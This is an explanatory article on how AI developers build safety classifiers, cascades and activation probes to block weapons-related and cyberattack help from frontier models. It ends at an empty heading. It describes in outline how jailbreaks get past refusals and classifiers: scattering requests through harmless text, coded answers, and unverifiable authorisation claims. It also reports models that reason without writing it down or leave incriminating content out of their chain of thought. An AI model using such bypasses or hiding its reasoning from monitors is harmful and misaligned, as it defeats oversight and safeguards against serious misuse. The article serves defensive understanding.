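# Safety classifiers on frontier language models, and how conversational context gets past them

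## What is a safety classifier, and why does a model that already refuses need one?

A safety classifier is an AI system that runs alongside a large language model, scores the text going in and out for harm, and can stop the model from answering. It is usually smaller than the model it guards. Developers put them on their strongest models to cover a few subjects where an answer could help someone do serious damage, mainly biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks.

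One model that runs this way is Anthropic's Claude Fable, first offered to the general public in June 2026. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the classifiers flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place. This is called a fallback, and in the early data it happened in fewer than one session in twenty.

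Fable has also had safety training, and it declines many dangerous requests with no classifier involved. It has both safeguards because of how a language model produces its answers.

### How a model answers, and how it refuses

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, the model processes all the text available to it, called its context window. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the part of the answer already written. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

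A model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, rather than looking up a rule. It refuses when the text in the window makes "I can't help with that" a more likely continuation than the first line of a recipe. A model trained only to predict internet text would often continue with the recipe. Developers change these probabilities with safety training. They show the model better answers, or rate the answers it gives, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it refuses when they want it to. Methods differ in detail. OpenAI introduced one called "safe-completions" with GPT-5.

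A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry, its coding skill and its trained habit of being helpful. Because every word in the context window affects the next token, a user who changes the surrounding text also changes the odds of a refusal.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways of being wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes, and the one most people use daily is the spam filter. The filter scores each incoming message by how much it looks like spam, say 0.97 for an offer of free watches and 0.02 for a note from a colleague. Messages that score above a threshold go to the junk folder, so with the threshold at 0.9, the watch offer goes to junk and the note goes to the inbox. A job offer in the junk folder is a false positive, a harmless message that the filter flagged. A forged bank letter in the inbox is a false negative,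 a harmful message that the filter missed. Lowering the threshold catches more forged letters but also sends more job offers to junk. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as some job offers score higher than some forged letters.

Safety classifiers apply the same scheme to conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one that checks an answer as the model writes it. At each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold.

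Some harmful requests come from people who are studying the filter. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets help the safeguards were meant to prevent. The basic idea is to disguise a forbidden request as an acceptable one. Most jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable describes a universal jailbreak as letting a user treat the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

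Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention because a would-be weapon-maker without expert training would need a lot of help. Sharma and colleagues reason that such a person has to ask about many different steps, needs specifics at each one, and cannot check the model's advice, so a jailbreak that yields a single answer of doubtful quality doesn't help them much. The argument is weaker for an expert who lacks only one piece of information, and Anthropic has conceded that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough.

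Developers pay for red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a safeguard, so they can find jailbreaks before others do.

Some requests are hard to judge even when they involve no trickery, because the knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for security flaws, which defenders do to repair them and an attacker may do as the first step of a break-in. The two requests can be identical word for word, differing only in who is asking and with whose permission, and a classifier can't check either directly.

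### Why refusal alone fell short

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced work by Sharma and colleagues, reports a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time. With only the model's own refusals as protection, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding classifiers to the same model cut that to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% doesn't show how often the model complied with plain harmful requests. The test also used a fixed list of prompts, and a human attacker who can learn from failures and try again is harder to stop.

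Finding the attacks did not take rare skill, either. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), many highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known in May 2025 and bypassed the refusals of most models that had no classifiers.

Refusal training has improved since then, though not evenly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the company's previous flagship, including over long exchanges. In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.1, reported a slight regression. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In practice,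 users exploit that second weakness when they talk a model out of refusing, by giving it a reason that it can't check and that stays in the context window with everything else. Because each new model is trained with many aims, a developer can't count on its refusals being as reliable as the previous model's.

A classifier only produces a score and doesn't converse with the user, so it has no trained habit of helpfulness for an attacker to exploit. But it still reads the user's words, which can mislead it.

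A practical advantage of a separate classifier is that it can be updated quickly, without retraining the main model. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a trial on roughly 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which the researchers split by date. They had a language model write variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same body of red-teaming, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. A wholly new kind of attack could take weeks or months to address.

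Anthropic had to use this advantage publicly in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that the company trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Developers can loosen safeguards too, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August.

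Separate classifiers also let a developer treat customers differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets the model with stricter safeguards, while vetted laboratories and security teams can get it with some safeguards relaxed. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to lift for one customer, though training also allows some flexibility. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

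### From comment filters to guard models

Automatic filters for harmful text are older than chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, released Perspective, a tool that scored online comments for toxicity and let websites choose their own thresholds. Early providers of language models policed their customers similarly. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic help page, describes automated action against users based on rules and thresholds, with people reviewing edge cases.

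The next step was to use a language model as the filter. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter model. Its only task is to label a message in a conversation as safe or unsafe, using a written list of forbidden categories, and to name the category if the message is unsafe. Anyone could download it and rewrite the list. Google and the Allen Institute for AI released their own open guard models in 2024.

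These models covered a broad range of ordinary bad content, such as hate speech and advice on crime. Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in early 2025, were designed to block a narrower range of content from people who would try harder to get it. They are named after their "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed, which permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses that list to write the training examples. Anthropic deployed the system with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to require it, because it wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them early.

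Since then, classifiers have come to need less compute and cover more subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it and leaves most of the screening to a first stage that uses very little compute. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The current version, Fable 5.2 (November 2026), is also the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

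### The layers around a classifier

No developer relies on classifiers alone. Anthropic has published the most detail about its other safeguards, and they fall roughly into six layers.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Before release | Sets out which uses the developer forbids, and so what the other layers should look for |
| Access controls | Before a request | Reserve the less restricted versions of a model for vetted people and organisations |
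| Safety training | While the model answers | Makes refusals likely |
| Safety classifiers | Before and during the answer | Block a flagged exchange or hand it to a weaker model |
| Later review of logs | After the answer | Looks for misuse, and for jailbreaks that got through |
| Outside reports and rapid response | Over days or weeks | Rewards people who report jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets, and repairs the classifiers |

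A classifier that runs during a conversation has to keep up with the answer and cost little per request. One that reads the logs overnight can be slower and larger, and it can compare many conversations. Some misuse is visible only through such a comparison, because the user has spread a project over dozens of innocent-looking requests. For this reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including that of business customers, which is a real loss of privacy.

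A recent addition to this layer uses the main model itself as a classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the stronger classifier is also an AI system, a harm that both missed would not lower these figures. But the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A model that has just been persuaded to give a harmful answer may still recognise the harm afterwards, because judging a finished conversation is a different task from continuing one, and the model no longer has an answer to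 give.

Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the study of industrial accidents. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Adding layers therefore helps only to the extent that their holes are in different places. Access controls check a person's credentials, which a false story in the chat can't change. Safety training, classifiers and self-assessment all rely on the text of the conversation, so a false story there can affect all of them at once.

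## How do classifiers screen a request and an answer?

Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot with safety classifiers why some pesticides are poisonous to people. One classifier scores the question before the main model writes anything, and the scoring continues while the model writes its answer. The student probably won't notice, because the question is harmless and the scores should stay low.

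### Checking the request, then the answer

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used two classifiers. An input classifier scored the question, and if the score was above the threshold, the system blocked the request before the main model wrote anything. Otherwise, an output classifier scored the answer as the main model wrote it, without access to the question.

Chatbots show people the text as the model writes it, so the output classifier scores the answer at every token, a method engineers call streaming classification. Classifying the complete answer would be easier, but a long answer can take minutes, and holding it back would make the product feel slow.

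Streaming makes both kinds of error harder to avoid. The user can read each part of the answer as soon as it appears, so the classifier has to act on early signs of harm instead of waiting for proof. It also scores the answer at every token, so a thousand-token answer gets a thousand scores, and one wrong score is enough to cut the student off mid-sentence.

Splitting the work also left a gap, because neither classifier received both the question and the answer. If an earlier message has given ordinary words a private meaning, an answer written in those words can look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both classifiers by scattering a request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer.

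Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. As the main model writes, the exchange classifier scores the new tokens in small batches, using everything before each batch as context.

The classifier doesn't reread the whole conversation for every batch, which would be very slow when the conversation is long. The classifier is itself a language model, and its intermediate results for earlier text stay the same when new text is added at the end. The software stores those results and processes only the new tokens. Developers call this caching, and they use it for the main model too.

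The researchers built the exchange classifier without a new training method, by giving their existing input classifier the answers to read as well. They had fine-tuned that classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the separate input and output classifiers. It also cost about 50% more to run, because a Haiku-sized model had replaced an even smaller one for reading the answers.

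This screening works only if the classifier receives the same text as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues report that during development, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifier was, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

### What happens when a classifier fires

The developer decides what happens when a score passes the threshold. The system can block the request or halt the answer, but both leave the user with nothing useful. It can also fall back to a weaker model, which still answers. Claude Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised in Fable 5's launch announcement to tell users whenever this happens.

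Falling back to an older model makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the newest model has. Anthropic was concerned about Fable 5's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws and at biology research. Handing a request to Opus 4.8 removes that extra skill but still gives the user an answer from a capable model. Fallback would make less sense for information that the older model could supply just as well, because the system would then have to rely on that model's own safeguards.

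Fallback also makes false positives less harmful. A user who gets a slightly worse answer loses less than one who gets no answer, so the developer can flag more requests. Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of requests related to bioweapons, but at launch Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 for most requests related to biology and chemistry, harmful or not. The company said it had put a quick and safe release ahead of precision. A biologist who wanted Fable 5 for its scientific ability therefore got most answers from Opus 4.8.

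If Fable 5's classifiers flag a hacking task and Opus 4.8 completes it as the fallback, a tester could mistakenly credit Fable 5 with the success. For its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic therefore switched Fable 5 to a mode that blocks flagged requests. In that mode, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the tasks. These evaluations measured how much the classifiers cover, since nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. Anthropic tested resistance to jailbreaks separately.

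Users who compare models, or who run a long research project on one, need the notice to know which model wrote each answer. Without it, they could blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes or publish results under the wrong model's name.

But a visible safeguard also helps attackers, because they learn immediately that an attempt has failed and can try something else. One of Anthropic's internal tests allowed for this by giving an automated red-teamer 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and letting it restart or rewind the conversation when the safeguards blocked it. A hidden safeguard would give attackers less feedback, but it would also mislead every honest user it affected, and classifiers this broad affect many honest users.

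OpenAI can switch on stricter refusals for high-risk accounts. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also gives its monitoring systems more context on those accounts. The stricter refusals are only partly visible as a safeguard, because users will notice them but may have trouble telling them from the refusals everyone gets.

### Cascades: a cheap check before an expensive one

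Running a good classifier on every conversation is expensive, and nearly all conversations are harmless. A cascade saves money by having a cheap classifier check everything first and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive one, which makes the decision. Anthropic compares this to escalating a case to a manager.

The first classifier, which uses less computing, doesn't have to be very precise. If it raises a false alarm over the student's question about pesticides, the second classifier checks the exchange, finds nothing wrong, and the answer continues. The mistake uses some extra computing, but the student doesn't notice it. The developer can therefore set the first classifier's threshold much lower than they could if every flag led to a refusal.

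In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage was a model about a third as large and as costly. The first stage checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the costs are:

- first stage: 0.333 × 100% of traffic = 0.333
- second stage: 1 × 10% of traffic = 0.1
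- total: 0.433

So the cascade should use less than half as much compute as running the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute (0.333 / 0.433), even though it uses less than the second stage each time it runs.

The cascade was measured to use 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, a larger saving than the factor of 2.3 that the simple arithmetic predicts. But the newer Haiku classifier would have cut compute threefold without any cascade, largely because of more efficient software. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than predicted.

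The 77% figure also means that even if the first stage had escalated nothing, compute use would have fallen by less than a quarter. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that used far less compute.

Unlike a single classifier, a cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would have caught, because that stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their red-teaming data, which sends a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

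### Probes: using work the main model has already done

Before a model answers a question, it processes the whole conversation in a series of steps called layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. The activations across these layers usually contain information about whether the conversation is heading towards something harmful.

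A probe is a very cheap classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues used are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the activations at one token are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the probe computes

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. The sum z is called a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function converts it to a probability of harm:

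p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.98, and a logit of −4 gives 0.02. Statisticians have used the same formula for decades in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Safety classifiers apply it to a new kind of input.

The probe takes little compute because it needs only one multiplication and one addition per weight. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out the work of producing the activations because the main model has to do that work anyway to answer.

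The probe worked best when the researchers gave it the activations from every layer. In their tests, about 1.4% of attacks got past this version, and more got through when they used fewer layers.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, offer a possible explanation. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations at the end of a prompt pointed in a "harmful" direction. This measure tended to rise steadily from the early layers to the late ones for harmful prompts, but it stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. A probe on a single layer would miss this pattern.

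HERALD is an input classifier that works from the shape of this curve. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, its best version had an F1 score of 98.4 out of 100, against 96.9 for the best of four separate guard models. F1 accounts for both missed harms and false alarms. But on two benchmarks of more ordinary content, the best guard model scored about 4 and 8 points higher than HERALD. HERALD also runs only once, before the answer begins, so it can't screen what the model then writes.

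### Teaching a probe to judge an unfinished answer

Training a probe for streaming is awkward because each training example is a complete exchange labelled harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, before the exchange is complete. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training to deal with this.

The first change was to average the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

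z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Here zₜ is the logit at token t, and z̄ₜ is the average that the probe is trained on. Suppose the student's answer contains one alarming chemical name, with a logit of 8, among fifteen harmless tokens with logits of −4. Without averaging, the probability of harm at that token would be above 0.99, and the system would halt the answer. The average over the 16-token window is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. A passage that is harmful throughout keeps a high average. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

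In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores one number between tokens instead of sixteen.

The other change is to the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Suppose two training examples begin with the same question about pesticides, but one stays on pesticides and the other moves on to making a nerve agent. Ordinary training counts every token in the second example as harmful, including the opening question. The probe would be penalised for scoring the opening high in the first example and low in the second. It would settle on a probability of about 0.5 for the opening, which is harmless, so the chemistry student's conversations would all start with a raised score.

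To avoid this, the researchers gave each token's penalty a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

total loss = v₁ℓ₁ + v₂ℓ₂ + … , with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all tokens)

The penalty ℓₜ is the usual one for predicting probabilities and is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The weights vₜ add up to 1 and are much larger where the probe's score is high. The constant τ controls how much larger. If τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring passage counts, and if it is very large, all tokens count equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

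With that setting, suppose the probe gives the opening question an average logit of −4 and the nerve-agent passage a logit of 4. A token in the passage then has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a token in the opening. The probe can correctly score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

The same weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe gives a logit of 4 to a passage in the example that stays harmless, that passage gets most of the weight and the loss is large. This suits a streaming classifier, because a single false alarm is enough to end an answer. Scoring everything low doesn't avoid the penalty on harmful examples, because the weights still add up to 1 and the loss stays high until some part of the harmful exchange gets a high score.

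Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best. The researchers then compared it with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set every classifier to flag 0.1% of a large public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let fewer attacks through than the classifier that had served as the first stage of the cascade, and it almost matched the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

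This test used a fixed set of exchanges, so it can't show how well the probe would do against someone who adapts to it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, since the attacker can't observe the activations, but they still depend on the words in the conversation.

A probe's weights are tied to the activations of one model, so each new model needs a new probe, while a classifier that reads text can move from one model to the next. But probes are quick to train. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training examples and found that more didn't help.

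### Combining a probe with a classifier

The production design in Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, puts a probe at the front of a cascade. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

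So the probe's score determines which exchanges get a second look, and then carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score. A strong signal from either the probe or the classifier can outweigh a weak opposing signal from the other. For example, if the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.2, or a probability of about 0.77.

The researchers ran this system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the conversations. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than 1% of the escalated cases received a final score high enough for a refusal.

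The compute needed for screening fell about as much as expected from the earlier arithmetic. The first stage uses almost none, so nearly all the compute goes to running the Haiku classifier on 5.5% of traffic, which takes 0.055 units. The earlier cascade took 0.433 units, nearly eight times as much, and the researchers measured a roughly eightfold reduction.

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
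| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two text-reading classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% extra computing if it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. These percentages depend on the main model, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. Even so, 1% is small enough that a developer has little financial reason to leave the classifiers off.

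Adding a probe also made the system more accurate than the Haiku classifier alone. Combining two imperfect classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two scores have errors of the same typical size s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then the error of their average has a typical size of

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging the two classifiers doesn't reduce the error when their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). It reduces the error by about 13% when ρ is 0.5 and by about 29% when ρ is 0.

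Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Their two text-reading classifiers ranked the attacks similarly, and combining them improved results only modestly. The probe's ranking was less similar to the Haiku classifier's, and combining those two improved results much more, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the results a little. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the gain.

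The likely reason is that the two text-reading classifiers were small language models trained on the same examples, so the same wording tended to mislead both. The probe learned from similar examples, but it draws on the processing of a much larger model. Its errors still overlap with the classifier's to some extent, and averaging doesn't help against attacks that fool both.

According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI pursues the same goal by keeping classifier training separate from the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, "to decorrelate our safeguards". If the model and the classifiers learned from the same examples, a type of request missing from those examples could get past both.

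SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of a later model with different safeguards switched on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with its biology classifiers disabled rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them.

The refusal training had a gap, but the other safeguards covered it, so a tester who tried only the complete system would not have found the problem. SecureBio reported it, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers. This was a single benchmark, but it is a good reason to test each safeguard with the others turned off.

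### Topic filters and other first stages

The first stage of a cascade can screen for topic rather than harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts.

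A topic filter has a simpler task, and a false story about the user's purpose shouldn't affect it much. Someone who falsely claims to be a vaccine researcher is still asking about biology, so the request goes to the second stage for closer examination. The filter is more vulnerable to an attacker who hides the subject. It also escalates the biology questions of every student and working biologist, which is acceptable as long as the second stage is accurate and the developer is willing to pay for it. At launch, Fable 5 used biology as a trigger for fallback, and this breadth was much more of a nuisance there because users with harmless questions lost access to the better model.

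OpenAI has since added another kind of monitor to its real-time safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, because it was worried about the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, as well as about users misusing it. The monitor inspects the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. OpenAI applies it whenever the released model uses tools, such as running code or browsing the web, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power.

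In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. One cause is that when a probe averages over a whole conversation, thousands of harmless tokens dilute the signal from a few harmful sentences. The researchers developed probes that respond to the strongest signals in the text instead. They also found, as Anthropic did, that a probe works well together with a language model that checks the uncertain cases. Their findings informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini.

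Anthropic's 16-token window avoids this kind of dilution because it covers the same amount of text however long the conversation gets. But a longer conversation gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, which is short compared with the long coding sessions that current models handle, so the tests don't show how the probe performs in very long conversations.

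### Translating activations into text

A probe can only detect what its developers trained it to detect. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought can also detect problems that nobody anticipated, but it depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning, which the newest models do less reliably. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

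In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, whose team studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, concludes that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent.

One approach is to translate a model's activations into ordinary text. A person or another AI system can then read a description of whatever the activations seem to represent, rather than a probe's single score for one type of harm. This could combine the flexibility of reading the chain of thought with a probe's access to reasoning that the model never writes down. But the translation can be wrong, and there is no original text to check it against.

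## How is a classifier taught what to block?

The classifiers and probes described so far learned from labelled examples, so someone first had to decide what counts as harmful and then find thousands of examples of it. Real requests for help with nerve agents are rare, and having people write realistic ones, with answers, would be slow and risky. Sharma and colleagues therefore had a language model write the examples based on a constitution, their written list of what is and isn't allowed.

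### Writing the rules

The published constitution for chemical weapons has a short list of forbidden content and a much longer list of allowed content. The forbidden list includes obtaining, producing and weaponizing the most dangerous chemicals in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It also includes evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

About a third of the allowed list is ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory procedures. This part even permits very basic information about chemical weapons. The rest ranges from everyday requests, such as gardening advice, to crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting money. These crimes are "harmless" only in the sense that other safeguards, rather than this classifier, have to deal with them.

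Some entries reuse words from the forbidden list in innocent senses, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on those words alone. Examples include purifying natural gas, developing a "release system" for a computer program, and increasing one's concentration at work.

### Turning rules into examples

A "helpful-only" model, trained to help but not to refuse, writes requests covering every category in the constitution. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Because a dangerous question can have a safe answer in this training data, the output classifier has to judge the answer, not just the question.

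Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses. If a polite refusal stayed in the data with the label "harmful", the classifier would learn to treat refusals as harmful, so another language model looks for refusals and removes them.

The researchers then use software to vary the examples. It translates them, rephrases them, changes the standing instructions around them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each example keeps its label. In general, both more examples and more kinds of variation made the classifiers harder to get past.

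Automated red-teaming can add more examples by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and having it write new attacks. This helped with an early prototype, but the researchers left it out when they trained the chemical-weapons classifiers. Its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

Finally, they added a fixed collection of harmless requests. Contractors supplied these, and the researchers did not use customers' conversations.

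### Why the classifier needs harmless chemistry

Suppose a developer trained a classifier on requests about chemical weapons and a general collection of harmless requests. Nearly every example that mentioned a reagent or a reaction temperature would be harmful, because the harmless requests would mostly be about things like travel plans and spreadsheets. A classifier that flagged all chemistry would fit this data almost perfectly, but it would also flag a chemistry teacher's question about how to store acids safely.

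Adding harmless chemistry removes this shortcut. Both classes now contain reagents and temperatures, so the classifier has to learn what else separates them.

The harmless examples also help the classifier catch attacks. Developers usually set the threshold by deciding how many false positives they will accept. Say the limit is 5 in 1,000 harmless conversations, and ten of the thousand are chemistry lessons that score about 0.9. The threshold has to be above 0.9, so an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on similar lessons brings the ten lessons' scores down to 0.3, and the other harmless conversations also score low, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack.

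Sharma and colleagues measured this effect by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from the allowed list. Both versions had the general collection of harmless requests. The generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Leaving out any one of chemistry, the other harmless topics, or the harmful topics outside chemistry also made the classifiers worse.

The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of hard graduate-level questions. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. The allowed list may also have contributed, since its chemistry entries lean towards household and school topics.

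### Training the classifiers and setting the thresholds

A developer could skip this training, give a large model the rules, and ask it to decide what to block. Sharma and colleagues tried that with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including a version with 32 labelled examples in its instructions. Classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more attacks, caused fewer unnecessary refusals and cost less to run.

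The researchers started from a version of Haiku trained only to predict text. Versions with safety training did worse, probably because they had already learned a different definition of harm. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can apply a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

The input classifier receives the conversation inside a fixed text that describes the task and stops just before the verdict. Training adjusts the classifier until the correct verdict is the most likely continuation. The classifier also learns to flag attempts to set up a code with the main model, whatever the coded message is about.

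The output classifier needs a score at every token, so it has an extra component that produces a probability of harm, pₜ, at token t. During training, the score that the researchers compare with the label for the whole answer is

scoreₜ = (1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × (the highest of p₁, p₂, … pₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects the weights. Once ω reaches 1, the score can only rise or stay level as the answer gets longer. This matches how the system works in use, where a score of 0.1 at token 60 can't restore an answer that was halted after a score of 0.9 at token 40. A false alarm early in a harmless answer therefore counts against the classifier at every later token.

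To set the thresholds, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than without classifiers
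- on single WildChat requests, at most 5% false positives
- on OR-Bench, at most 5 percentage points more false positives than without classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues later used WildChat to set thresholds too.

### Drawing the line in cybersecurity

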